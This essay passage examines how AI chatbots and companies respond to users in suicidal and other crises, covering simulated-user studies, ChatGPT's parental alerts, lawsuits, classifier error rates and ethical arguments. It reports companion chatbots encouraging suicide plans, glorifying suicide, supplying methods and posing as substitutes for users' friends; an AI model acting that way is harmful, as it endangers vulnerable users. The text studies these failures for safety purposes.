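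A language model played the personas in 20-turn conversations with the public version of each chatbot. The researchers tested Replika, a companion app, three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader"), and four general assistants, including xAI's Grok. Each of the eight chatbots had ten conversations with every persona at each stage, for a total of 960. GPT-5.4 then graded every reply for nine harmful behaviours and seven protective ones.

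Liao and colleagues use "escalation" to mean that a chatbot makes a crisis worse, not that it brings in someone from outside the conversation. They focus on three such behaviours, which are glorifying or normalising suicide, moving the user closer to acting, and giving the user methods of suicide. Of the 240 companion-app conversations at the planning stage, 170 (71%) contained at least one of these, and about a third of those 170 contained all three.

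The table's last column adds up the average counts of the three behaviours.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour | Instances of the three behaviours per planning-stage conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 4.1 |
| Character.AI, bully cheerleader | 86.7% | 3.7 |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 6.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 1.3 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 4.4 |
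| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | Under 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 0.3 |

Character.AI's best friend character did worse than its bully on the three behaviours, so the bully alone does not explain the platform's results. The best friend tended to agree warmly with whatever the user wrote, including her plans. Similarly, when the widow said she was about to end her life, Replika answered as if wishing her a good night. In another conversation, Character.AI's content filter intervened only at turn 18, and the character returned to the subject in the next turn.

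The general assistants often failed in a different way, by displacing human connection or taking the place of professional care. These two behaviours made up two-thirds of the harmful behaviours that the judge found in Grok's planning-stage replies. Displacing human connection alone made up about three-quarters of GPT-5.5's much smaller total. A chatbot can therefore follow the rules about methods and hotlines fairly well and still present itself as a replacement for the user's friends.

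Companion apps also rarely gave referrals. At the ideation stage, 5.4% of their conversations included crisis resources or advice to seek urgent help, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants. At the planning stage, the figures were 17.9% and 96.7%. Brewster and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2025, when they posed as teenagers in an emergency.

Character.AI has promised a hotline pop-up since October 2024. The 17.9% result suggests a serious failure to keep that promise, but the judge graded the chatbot's turns and may have missed a pop-up that appeared outside them. The result doesn't show a breach of California's law, because that law protects users in California and the study was set in Singapore.

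Chatbots that recognised the danger did not always reply safely. Grok fully recognised it in 85% of its conversations, yet nearly as many conversations contained five or more instances of harmful behaviour. Character.AI's characters recognised danger less often as it became more obvious. They fully recognised it in 62–88% of conversations at the ideation stage, depending on the character, but in 17–28% at the planning stage.

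The percentages depend heavily on how GPT-5.4 graded the conversations. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but they did not check whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly, and one of the models it graded, GPT-5.5, is also made by OpenAI. Its threshold was also low, since it found at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of the conversations with GPT-5.5 and with Claude Sonnet 5. The grading alone could explain the small gap between those two, but probably not the larger gap between them and the companion apps.

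Two of the personas were under 18, although Character.AI had barred minors from open-ended chat months before the tests. The researchers presumably used accounts that the company treated as adult. Their results therefore suggest what a teenager who got past the age check might encounter, but not how often teenagers get past it.

### After the user declines help

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested whether chatbots keep recommending help after a user sees a hotline number and replies that she would rather keep talking to the chatbot. In September 2026, they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies.

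The user opened with one of 15 statements that clinicians had adapted from a standard scale of suicide risk. The statements ranged from wishing never to wake again to intending to die that day. Whenever the chatbot recommended a person or service outside the conversation, the user declined, up to ten times. She then changed the subject to medieval history. The researchers tested each opening statement ten times with each chatbot.

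Every conversation contained a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. After the first refusal, the chatbots behaved differently. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash recommended help again after 9.94 of the ten refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so after 0.01. The table gives results for six of the 17 chatbots.

| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Recommended help again after the change of subject | Replies to refusals that asked about the user's safety |
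|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.7% | 97.0% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 34.0% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 76.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 1.3% | 83.5% |

For the first column, the researchers stopped counting the user's refusals at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that paused and came back to the subject later still scored close to zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored low on this measure, but it kept asking whether the user was safe, and in three-quarters of conversations it recommended help again after she had changed the subject to castles. DeepSeek V4 Pro also asked about safety while she was refusing, but it almost never recommended help again later.

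Gemini 3.7 Flash has the opposite weakness. It almost always repeated its recommendation but rarely asked how much danger she was in. A company could count that as perfect compliance with a rule requiring referrals, but someone who has already said no nine times is unlikely to be persuaded by hearing the same suggestion again.

When a user refuses to call, asking why would probably help more than just urging her again. One user may fear being overheard, and another may have called before and found it useless, so they need different suggestions. Of the 8,818 replies that urged a user to seek help after she had refused, only 173 (2%) asked what was stopping her.

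Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. The correlation was strong (−0.80), but it rests on 17 chatbots, several of them closely related. This is worrying because a user who says the chatbot is the only one she can talk to may be losing her friends as well as risking her life. A chatbot that accepts that role may spare her from feeling rejected that night but leave her more isolated afterwards.

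The chatbots kept recommending help only somewhat longer when she described greater danger, through an average of 4.3 refusals when she intended to act and 3.0 when she expressed a passive wish to be dead. The difference was larger after the change of subject, when the chatbots made a new referral in 68% of the conversations about an intention to act and 40% of those about a passive wish.

The newer version persisted less than the older one in all five pairs tested, and persistence fell by about half in both of OpenAI's pairs. OpenAI's own scores for replies to suicidal users rose in October 2025, but a chatbot can improve on such a measure without becoming more persistent. Nepal and colleagues could not tell why persistence had fallen, and they don't claim that more persistence is always better. They found no evidence on which way of continuing the conversation leads people to accept help.

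The tests used the interface for software developers, without the hidden instructions or safety features that a company may add to its consumer app. In the apps, Claude's helpline banner and Gemini's hotline panel appear separately from the reply. The tests gave the user no age, history or reasons, and she always refused in the same words.

Even ten referrals are still a level 2 response, and these tests did not cover alerts or emergency calls.

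### Results by type of crisis

When the Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025, researchers were still mostly testing chatbots with single questions. A study led by RAND, an American research organisation, had just appeared in *Psychiatric Services*. It found that three popular chatbots handled questions about suicide inconsistently (DRG News, 2025), but it did not test back-and-forth conversation (Fortune, 2025). One of the researchers, Ateev Mehrotra, complained that chatbots mostly tell a suicidal person to call a hotline and offer nothing more. A year later, Gemini 3.7 Flash still mostly did this.

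*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) also tested single messages, but compared several types of crisis. Its 2,044 messages came from public collections of counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations. GPT-4o-mini sorted them into six types of crisis, or none. Five models then answered each message three times, and GPT-4o-mini scored the 30,660 replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

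Overall, between 0.26% and 2.79% of each model's replies received the lowest score. All five models did worst on self-harm, followed by suicidal thoughts.

- Grok-4-fast gave harmful replies to 17.5% of messages about self-harm and 6.4% of those about suicidal thoughts.
- DeepSeek-v3.2 did so in 1.9% and 1.0% of cases.
- Llama-4-scout, a Meta model, gave harmful replies to 4.8% of the self-harm messages, and GPT-4o-mini to 2.9%.
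- GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, never exceeded 1.2% for any type of crisis.

Most models did best on acute anxiety and substance abuse, while the two dangers that companies treat most seriously drew the worst replies. This doesn't mean that companies neglect them. Some users asked for dangerous information without describing their own state, and the models tended to answer as if the question were harmless. The researchers also wrote separate scoring criteria for each type of crisis, so the definition of a harmful reply could differ between self-harm and anxiety.

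GPT-4o-mini's scores fell within one point of a human rater's 84% of the time, while two human raters came that close to each other 95% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the five models tested, but its scores don't seem biased in its own favour, because its replies received the lowest average.

GPT-4o-mini's low average came partly from stock answers. It often told suicidal users that it was sorry but could not provide the help they needed, then suggested a professional. Such replies typically scored 3, and about 27% of its replies to suicidal users fell in the middle of the scale. The stock answers do little direct harm, but they resemble the cold referrals that OpenAI's own Model Spec treats as violations.

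None of the six types covers eating disorders or abuse by someone else. Liao and colleagues list eating disorders and child safety as subjects for future work. The 2025 tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and by Brewster and colleagues included some material on eating disorders and sexual assault, but their overall figures combine these with other dangers.

These tests therefore can't show whether companies break their own rules more often for eating disorders than for suicide. For abuse, companies promise so little that testers would have few rules to check. Researchers have focused on much the same dangers as companies and legislators, which makes failures to handle other dangers easier to overlook.

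### Trials of ChatGPT's alerts to parents

A family can see a poor reply on the screen, but nothing shows them that an alert should have been sent and wasn't. Testing the alerts requires linking a parent's account to an invented teenager's, writing messages that should trigger an alert, and waiting to see whether one arrives.

The Spanish newspaper El País posed as three fictional teenagers on ChatGPT, asked about suicide, drugs and sex, and showed the results to five mental health experts. In December 2025, La Nación's *El lado siniestro de ChatGPT* reported the conclusion that ChatGPT still gave teenagers information that could endanger them and might alert their parents too late.

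A month later, BrightCanary's *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* described a test using an account for an invented 13-year-old with parental notifications switched on. Over several weeks, the tester sent messages as explicit as "I want to end my life" and never received an alert. BrightCanary sells software for monitoring children, so it benefits if parents distrust OpenAI's alerts, but the messages should have triggered one under OpenAI's published rules.

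The film-review site Movieguide reported that alerts sometimes did not arrive and sometimes came up to 24 hours after the conversation. A delay that long could make an alert useless to the parent of a suicidal teenager, and it far exceeds the hour OpenAI now allows for reviewing Trusted Contact cases.

These trials show that alerts can fail, but they are too small to show how often. An account that receives no alert in several weeks counts as one failure, even if the tester sent dozens of messages, because a single fault may have blocked every alert. OpenAI's reviewers might also have recognised the account as a test. If they did, the trial is weaker evidence of how they would treat a real child, though it is hard to see how they could safely rely on such a guess.

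Common Sense Media also tested ChatGPT after the parental controls appeared. Torney and Radesky report that the group found gaps and rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall and "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support.

The El País and BrightCanary trials took place before OpenAI added alerts for eating disorders, so they can't show how those alerts compare with the ones for self-harm. A fair test of the newer alerts would be harder to run, because someone can state a suicidal intention in one sentence, while an eating disorder may become apparent only after weeks of questions about food. A tester would have to keep up the pretence for that long.

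The under-18 tests that OpenAI has begun adding to its system cards cover self-harm and eating disorders, along with violence, sexual content, and age-restricted goods and services. OpenAI gave no scores when it announced the tests in August 2026. If OpenAI published separate results for self-harm and eating disorders, they could show whether the model follows its rules equally well on both topics.

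However, these tests measure what the model writes, not whether an alert goes out. To assess the alerts, OpenAI would need to publish, for each danger, how many conversations its software flagged, how many its reviewers confirmed and how many alerts it sent. It could estimate how many cases the software missed by having clinicians read a random sample of unflagged conversations, but more strangers would then read teenagers' chats.

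### What simulated users cannot show

These studies use simulated users, so they can measure whether a reply meets a standard but not whether it helps anyone. Real patients' experiences with general chatbots were worse than the referral figures suggest. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* surveyed people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital. Of the 197 who answered, 121 had used a chatbot in a personal crisis, and 82 of them (68%) found it unhelpful.

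That survey has its own bias, because people who got enough help from a chatbot may never have gone to the clinic, and people who died could not answer. It also recorded whether patients found the chatbot helpful, which doesn't show whether it made them safer.

False alarms are equally hard to study this way. In the trials of ChatGPT's alerts, testers sent only messages that deserved an alert, so they could detect missed dangers but not unnecessary messages to parents. Testers could look for false alarms by having invented teenagers write sad songs, quote novels or complain about exams, but they wouldn't learn how common such messages are among real teenagers or how real families react to mistaken alerts.

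False alarms are probably most common where experts disagree. When one expert in Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' study classed a message as an anxiety crisis, another classed it as no crisis about half the time. The experts disagreed much less often about which messages expressed suicidal thoughts. If OpenAI extended its alerts to acute anxiety, its reviewers would probably disagree about many more cases, and more parents would receive alerts that another reviewer would have withheld.

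Tests with simulated users also can't measure how many real users stay silent out of fear. A teenager who knows that her mother may receive a message can decide to write nothing. Suppose ChatGPT's alerts caught 90% of the teenagers with linked accounts who wrote about suicide, but fear of the alerts stopped half of those who would otherwise have written (both figures are invented). The alerts would then catch only 45% of the teenagers who would have written if there were no alerts, but a test with simulated teenagers would still show a 90% success rate.

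The company could start by comparing real accounts before and after linking. But if linked teenagers mentioned suicide less often, it would not know whether they felt better, had become more guarded or had moved to another chatbot. It would need to ask some of them, perhaps in an anonymous survey run by outside researchers.

Mistakes about when to alert someone could do the most harm to people who confide only in a chatbot. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the journalist Laura Reiley's daughter, the woman who had asked ChatGPT for help with her suicide note. An alert might have brought her parents to her in time, but if she had known that one was possible, she might not have told ChatGPT either.

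## Why suicide draws the strongest response

OpenAI may now contact a teenager's parent about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, but it has announced no such alert for delusions, violence at home or losing every friend. The table shows the strongest response the company had said it would make when a user's messages suggested each danger. It excludes measures that apply to every user or every teenager, such as reminders to take a break.

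| Threat | End of 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 5: alert to a linked parent | 5: alert to a linked parent or an adult's Trusted Contact |
| Eating disorders | 2: referral to offline support | 5: alert to a linked parent |
| Abuse by someone else | 2: referral, apart from reports of some sexual crimes against children | The same |
| Psychosis or mania | 3: some sensitive chats move to a safer model | 3: no alert |
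| Emotional dependence | 2: encouragement to turn to other people; possibly 3, as for psychosis | The same |
| Loss of education or friendship | 2: encouragement to talk to friends | 3 for education: ChatGPT may steer a teenager who wants quick homework answers to a study mode. Friendship: still 2 |

Like OpenAI, Meta has parental alerts for suicide, and its planned system for contacting emergency services would take it to level 6. It has announced no alerts for the other dangers.

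The survival line doesn't explain this pattern. Abuse threatens bodily integrity, yet chatbots mostly respond to it as they do to the loss of friends, and they responded to eating disorders the same way until August 2026.

### What OpenAI has said about its reasons

OpenAI started with acute self-harm, and in October 2025 it explained why it turned to psychosis and mania next. It considered them relatively common emergencies with very intense and serious symptoms, and thought its suicide work already covered depression at its most acute. The clinicians it consulted agreed with the choice. These reasons concern how severe a danger is and how quickly it develops.

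OpenAI has also cited privacy and freedom to defend its restraint towards adults. When it announced the eating disorder alerts, it said it was focusing on "moments when offline support may matter most", but it didn't explain why those moments included eating disorders and not abuse.

None of these posts mentions lawsuits, the availability of hotlines or the cost of reviewers as a reason for prioritizing one danger over another. Explanations based on those factors are inferences from the timing of OpenAI's decisions and the pattern in the table.

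### Liability after a death

The psychiatrist Joe Pierre told Psychiatric Times (2026) that at least ten lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI were known by the end of 2025. They involved ten people, seven of whom had died by suicide. The dates also suggest that legal and political pressure mattered. OpenAI published its account of its safeguards on the day the Raines sued. Altman announced stricter rules for teenagers on the day Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified to the Senate, as PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT won't talk to teens about suicide any more* noted. But OpenAI had already announced plans for parental controls, so the hearing can't have prompted those plans.

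American law used to make suicide one of the hardest deaths to sue over. Under the "suicide rule", courts treated a person's decision to end her life as a new cause, which broke the causal link between her death and anyone else's earlier wrongdoing. *The Causes of Minor Suicide* (Toomey, 2023) traces the rule to a time when English and early American law treated suicide as a crime. Courts made an exception if the defendant had caused "insanity" that led to an irresistible impulse.

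Courts applied the exception inconsistently. In 1994 an Ohio court dismissed a case about a teenager who died by suicide after being abused by an adult, holding that suicide was not a foreseeable result of abuse. That same year, a Wyoming court let a claim proceed because years of sexual abuse might have made a suicide involuntary.

Many courts still apply the suicide rule, but others now ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the death. Toomey cites the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. For example, a hospital may be careless to leave a patient alone because of the risk that she will kill herself. If she does, that risk has come about, so it makes little sense for her suicide to excuse the hospital. *Abolishing the Suicide Rule* (Long, 2019) called for an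 end to special treatment of suicide in such cases.

Nevada's highest court dropped the "suicide rule" for medical malpractice in 2025, according to *Nevada Supreme Court abandons "suicide rule" and adopts proximate cause analysis* (2025). A provider may now be liable if careless treatment makes a patient's suicide reasonably foreseeable. The following year, Washington's Supreme Court let the families of four people who had died by suicide sue Amazon over a product it had sold them. Amazon had argued that the suicides were a superseding cause and that it had no duty to prevent them. The court did not decide whether Amazon was to blame.

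California, where the Raines and many other families have sued, has a mixed record on liability for suicide. In *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co* (1978, Justia), a judge told the jury that a defendant was not liable if the person who died had been able to control the impulse. The trial court later ordered a new trial, partly because of that instruction. In a separate case, the state's Supreme Court ruled that a church was not liable for the suicide of a man its clergy had counselled, even if a counsellor had reason to believe he would kill himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit Blaming Suicide on Clergy Malpractice Killed*.

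OpenAI could compare itself to the church, since ChatGPT isn't a licensed therapist either. The Raines could compare it to a treatment provider. Watson's *Rehabilitation center that could reasonably foresee its patient's suicide may not assert* describes a case in which a centre could not use a patient's suicide as a defence because it could have foreseen the death. A chatbot company has less control over a user than a rehabilitation centre has over a patient, but it may have a far more detailed record of the user's thoughts. Universities are perhaps a closer comparison, and *Preventing Student Suicide* describes how a Massachusetts case opened them to limited liability.

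OpenAI's defence in the Raine case also depends on foreseeability. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and attributes the harm partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use". Its terms prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm. The claim about unforeseeable use looks weak, because OpenAI had been training ChatGPT since early 2023 to respond to people who wrote that they wanted to hurt themselves.

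Monitoring may weaken that defence further. In the Amazon case, the privacy group EPIC argued that Amazon's extensive customer data gave it more insight into how customers were likely to use products (EPIC's *Washington Supreme Court Allows Suicide Kit Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed*). If the Raines are right that OpenAI's software flagged Adam's messages 377 times, the same argument applies to OpenAI. A company that monitors for danger but doesn't act on what it finds may be in a worse legal position than one that doesn't monitor. That gives companies that already monitor their users a reason to add alerts, but it could also discourage others from monitoring at all.

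Nobody knows how large the legal risk is. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), it is unclear whether strict product liability applies to chatbots, because courts have usually treated software as a service. Negligence claims will probably depend on what caused each death. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, argues that a legal duty to protect or warn would bring some clarity.

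Fear of lawsuits explains the timing of OpenAI's action on suicide better than it explains whom the company protected. Six of the ten people in Pierre's count were adults, yet OpenAI introduced alerts for teenagers first and gave adults only an opt-in version about seven months later. Between the two releases, the mother of a 40-year-old Colorado man sued, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI called his death "very tragic" and said it was reviewing the complaint, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*.

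Liability explains the response to psychosis even less well. The Soelberg suits allege that ChatGPT fed a man's delusions before he killed his mother and himself. In 2026 a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced further suits that October, some over mental health harms rather than a death. OpenAI says it trains its models not to affirm delusional beliefs, but it has no alert for psychosis.

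Alerts can also create new grounds for a lawsuit. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, allege that 23 days before he died in April 2026, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that OpenAI told neither them nor the authorities. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) does not include a response from the company or mention whether the family had linked accounts. If they had, the parents could argue that a system OpenAI had advertised to parents failed them.

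### Crisis lines

Suicide prevention has an unusually well-developed network of helplines, such as 988 and Samaritans. A company can refer users to these services without building its own, and a legislature can require such referrals in a single sentence, as California did in SB 243.

That helps explain why nearly every company reaches level 2 for suicide. It doesn't explain why companies went further only for suicide, since alerting a parent doesn't involve a crisis line. OpenAI seems to have thought hotlines were not enough. In August 2025 it said it was exploring a network of licensed therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis became acute.

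The availability of a helpline doesn't fully explain why suicide draws the strongest response. Other dangers have helplines too, and ChatGPT could list some for abuse within weeks of its launch. Eating disorders fit the explanation better, because the best-known American helpline for them closed in 2023, but they have since come to draw a stronger response than abuse. For psychosis, OpenAI's example of a good reply to a frightened, delusional user suggests contacting a doctor, a friend or 988, the US suicide and crisis line.

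Escalation depends more on whether there is someone safe to tell. A parent is usually a sensible person to tell when a child is suicidal or starving herself, but if the child is being abused, the parent may be the one hitting her. In psychosis, the person who receives the alert may already be part of the delusion. The Soelberg family's suit alleges that ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's belief that his mother was spying on him. If he had named her as his contact and OpenAI had written to her about his chats, he might have taken the message as proof that she was spying.

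These are good reasons to choose the alert's recipient carefully, but they don't justify having no alert, because a teenager could name an aunt and an adult could name a doctor.

### How easily software can find the danger

A company can alert someone only if it notices the danger, which is difficult when a small share of users are at risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million people who used it each week in late 2025.

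A classifier's sensitivity is the share of at-risk users it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else it does not flag. OpenAI has not published either figure, so the rates below are invented. Both columns use a sensitivity of 99%.

| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk users flagged | 1.19 million | 1.19 million |
| Other users flagged | 7.99 million | 0.80 million |
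| Share of flags that are right | 13% | 60% |
| Full-time reviewers needed | About 22,000 | About 4,700 |

A classifier that is right about 99% of people at risk and 99% of everyone else would still be wrong about most of the people it flagged, because the first group has 1.2 million people and the second has nearly 799 million. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would find only 12,000 more people at risk, whereas cutting the error rate among everyone else from 1% to 0.1% would spare 7.2 million people a mistaken flag.

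The last row assumes that a reviewer spends five minutes on each flagged user and reads for 35 hours a week, which allows 420 cases a week. With 99% specificity, about 55,000 people would be flagged every hour. OpenAI says a small team reviews Trusted Contact cases and tries to finish within an hour, so the team can't be reviewing nearly that many.

Human review would remove most of the mistaken flags, but not all. If the flagging system had 99% specificity and reviewers dismissed 95% of its mistaken flags, about 400,000 would still get through each week. If OpenAI had someone to alert for every user, it would send about 400,000 frightening messages a week about people who had shown no explicit sign of suicidal planning.

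A company can make the workload manageable by flagging only the clearest cases or by covering fewer people. If a million teenagers had linked their accounts and the same rates applied to them, the classifier would flag about 11,500 a week, which 27 reviewers could handle. This may be one reason alerts began with linked teenagers, although OpenAI has never said so.

Rarity cannot explain why OpenAI escalated suicide and not emotional dependence. OpenAI estimated that each affected 0.15% of weekly users, so equally accurate classifiers would produce the same share of false alarms for both. Eating disorders are much more common, but their escalation came later. Rarity might have mattered for psychosis and mania, which OpenAI put at 0.07%. At that rate, a classifier with 99% sensitivity and specificity would be right about only about 6% of the users it flagged.

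The classifier could still be more accurate for some dangers than for others. A user can state a suicidal plan in one sentence, whereas OpenAI defines concerning dependence partly by what happens offline, such as attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships or obligations. A conversation can show that a girl has talked to ChatGPT for five hours, but not whether she skipped a friend's birthday to do so. Alerts about dependence might therefore be wrong more often than alerts about suicide, even though dependence is no rarer.

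Ease of detection may well explain why suicide came before eating disorders, but it can't explain why abuse lags behind both. "My father hits me" is about as explicit as "I want to die". Some messages of both kinds will be fiction or exaggeration, which is why OpenAI has reviewers. Eating disorders often show only through weeks of ambiguous questions about food, yet OpenAI decided that its reviewers could handle them.

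### Agreement that the outcome is bad

Almost everyone agrees that a fifteen-year-old's suicide is a terrible outcome, but people agree less about whether emotional dependence is harmful. An adult who talks to ChatGPT every evening may be neglecting her friends, or she may just enjoy the company. OpenAI distinguishes "healthy engagement" from concerning patterns of use. Altman has said that ChatGPT should flirt with adults who ask it to, so the company can hardly treat every sign of affection as an emergency.

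Disagreement of this kind is a plausible reason for not alerting anyone about dependence. If a reviewer told a mother that her daughter was too fond of ChatGPT, the mother might reasonably ask who decides how much is too much. OpenAI also has a self-interested reason to hesitate, because an alert about dependence would be a criticism of its own product. The company says its goal isn't to hold people's attention, and there is no direct evidence that commercial motives shaped the rules for alerts.

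However, agreement that something is bad does not reliably lead to protection from it. Hardly anyone defends child abuse, but a child who discloses it to ChatGPT mostly gets a referral. Similarly, moral disapproval of suicide was once so strong that courts applying the suicide rule blamed the person who had died and excused everyone else.

People may also agree that a danger is grave but disagree about how to respond. A man who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts is clearly in trouble, but telling him that strangers have read his chats and written to his brother could make his fear worse. OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about whether a chatbot's reply was desirable, and they would probably disagree at least as much about when to contact someone's family.

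### Privacy and adult autonomy

Privacy is the best-documented of the five explanations. OpenAI gave privacy as the reason for not reporting self-harm to the police, and Altman ranked safety above privacy and freedom only for teenagers. When OpenAI extended alerts to adults, it quoted the head of the American Psychological Association on the importance of "preserving their choice and autonomy".

These principles fit the differences between age groups well. Parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's receive alerts by default, while adult users have to opt in to alerts about themselves. The principles also explain why OpenAI has not promised to call the police about a suicidal adult, however serious the danger.

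Within an age group, they explain much less. A teenager's message about her father's violence is no more private than her message about suicide, so a rule that puts safety before privacy should allow an adult other than her father to be told about both. Privacy might even be a reason to send an alert about abuse, if she told ChatGPT because she wanted someone to know.

Consent creates a similar problem for the rules on adults. The argument for letting adults extend Trusted Contact to eating disorders applies equally to a manic episode or a violent partner, because in either case a friend would be told only if the user had agreed.

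Each false alarm lets a stranger read the private conversation of someone who was in no danger, and each extra category of danger adds more false alarms. A company that values privacy therefore has a reason to keep the list short and begin with the danger that can kill soonest. That would explain why suicide comes first and why there are no alerts about dependence.

It doesn't explain where abuse ranks. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI began with suicide, the danger behind the best-known deaths, then extended the same system to another illness that parents could help with, and has not yet built one for cases where a parent may be the abuser. This is an inference, and internal documents from the lawsuits could prove it wrong.

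### Default settings for friendship and education

OpenAI protects teenagers' broader wellbeing mainly through product design. ChatGPT for Teens, which it announced in August 2026, includes several protections of this kind.

- Break reminders encourage teenagers to step away from the chat.
- ChatGPT should avoid romantic talk, should not invite a teenager to lean on it emotionally, and should not suggest that it is conscious or can feel.
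- Homework reminders appear when a teenager seems to be trying to shortcut an assignment, and redirect her to Study Mode, which uses questions and step-by-step help.
- Warnings about uploading private images may spare her a humiliation later.

The limits on emotional language protect friendship and emotional development, and the study tools protect education and practical reason. According to OpenAI, someone has to change a setting to start new chats in Study Mode, schedule study hours, or set quiet hours, when a teenager can't use ChatGPT at all. The reminders and the limits on romantic language apply even if a family never opens the settings.

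Default settings avoid most of the difficulties of alerts. A break reminder doesn't require a classifier, a reviewer or a message to a parent. Homework reminders depend on software to judge what a teenager is doing, but a mistake does little harm. A teenager who only wanted to check an answer she had already worked out gets a few unnecessary questions.

The limits on emotional language also reach more people than the alerts to parents do. ChatGPT applies the limits to anyone it places in its teenage version, which includes everyone it estimates to be under 18, whether or not a parent has linked an account. It can alert parents that their child may be suicidal only if they have linked an account.

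OpenAI has extended some of this protection to adults. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. Those tests can improve how ChatGPT replies to millions of people without anyone reading their chats.

A default is weak because it treats every teenager alike. A girl who has lost all her friends gets the same break reminder as a girl who is about to see her friends. If the first girl has also stopped going to school, the study tools won't help her because she has no homework to ask about, and OpenAI has no procedure for telling her parents.

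## Whether survival should come before other functionings

Lawsuits and the limits of software may explain why OpenAI dealt with suicide first, but the company could still have been right to do so. The main arguments for putting survival first are that every other functioning depends on being alive, that death is permanent, that people with very different values agree that life matters, and that suicidal crises often pass. Most of these arguments also apply to starvation and assault.

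### What depends on being alive

The philosopher Henry Shue calls a right basic if people need it in order to enjoy any other right. In *Security and Subsistence*, a chapter of his book *Basic Rights*, he argues that people have a basic right not to suffer murder, torture, rape or assault, and that a right to subsistence, which includes adequate food, is just as well justified. Shue was writing about poverty and violence, not mental illness. But if his reasoning carries over to chatbots, it gives no grounds for ranking suicide above starvation or abuse.

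Thomas Pogge objects to Shue's view using the example of a kidnap victim whose captors beat and starve him. Pogge thinks the victim still enjoys his right not to lose his nationality arbitrarily, even though he has neither security nor food. Yonehara (2021), in *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?*, replies that the victim enjoys his nationality but does not enjoy it as a right. *Henry Shue on Basic Rights* also defends Shue, arguing that Pogge and two other critics misread him.

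Pogge's point holds for functionings, whoever is correct in the dispute about rights. Only death ends every functioning at once. A girl whose father hits her may still do well at school, and a woman with anorexia may still have close friends.

Survival can also depend on the broader functionings. In *Disadvantage*, Wolff and de-Shalit (2007) use "fertile functioning" for an achievement in one part of life that tends to bring benefits in others, and suggest having supportive friends as an example. They also cite a study of a heat wave in which isolation and fear of crime put elderly people's lives at risk. So even a company that cared only about keeping its users alive would have a reason to care whether they had friends.

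Wolff and de-Shalit also held 98 interviews with disadvantaged people and those who work with them. Six functionings emerged as the most significant: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, affiliation, control over one's environment, and the use of one's senses, imagination and thought. The interviewees were not a representative sample, and they may still have valued life above friendship, but they did not treat the last three functionings as luxuries.

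However, the cause of a problem doesn't always show how to treat it. Wolff and de-Shalit give the example of someone who became addicted to drugs because of parental abuse, and who may need medical treatment even after the abuse stops. A man who has become suicidal through loneliness needs help tonight, but finding new friends may take months.

### What cannot be undone

If OpenAI alerts a mother by mistake, it can apologise and her daughter can explain, but if a reviewer dismisses a real warning, the daughter may die. It therefore makes sense to act on weaker evidence of suicide risk than of a failing friendship.

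How much weaker depends on what an alert costs and whether it works. In rough terms, an alert is worth sending if

p × e × D > H

where p is the chance that the user will die without an alert, e is the chance that the alert would prevent that death, D is the harm of the death and H is the harm of the alert itself. Suppose that a death is 10,000 times as bad as an alert, and that an alert would prevent one death in five (both numbers are invented). OpenAI should then send the alert if the user's chance of dying is above one in 2,000. If survival took absolute priority, H would not count at all, and parents would receive a message about every sad song their children wrote.

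The same calculation can justify acting on a lesser loss. Suppose a teenager has a 50% chance of losing every friend, and that this would be 200 times as bad as an alert. If an alert had a one in five chance of preventing the loss, its expected benefit would be 20 times its harm (0.5 × 0.2 × 200). If the chance were one in 200, the benefit would be only half the harm. So the best reason not to alert a parent about loneliness may be that the alert probably wouldn't work, rather than that friendship matters too little.

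H can also be permanent. An alert that reaches an abusive father may lead to an injury that no apology repairs.

### What people with different values accept

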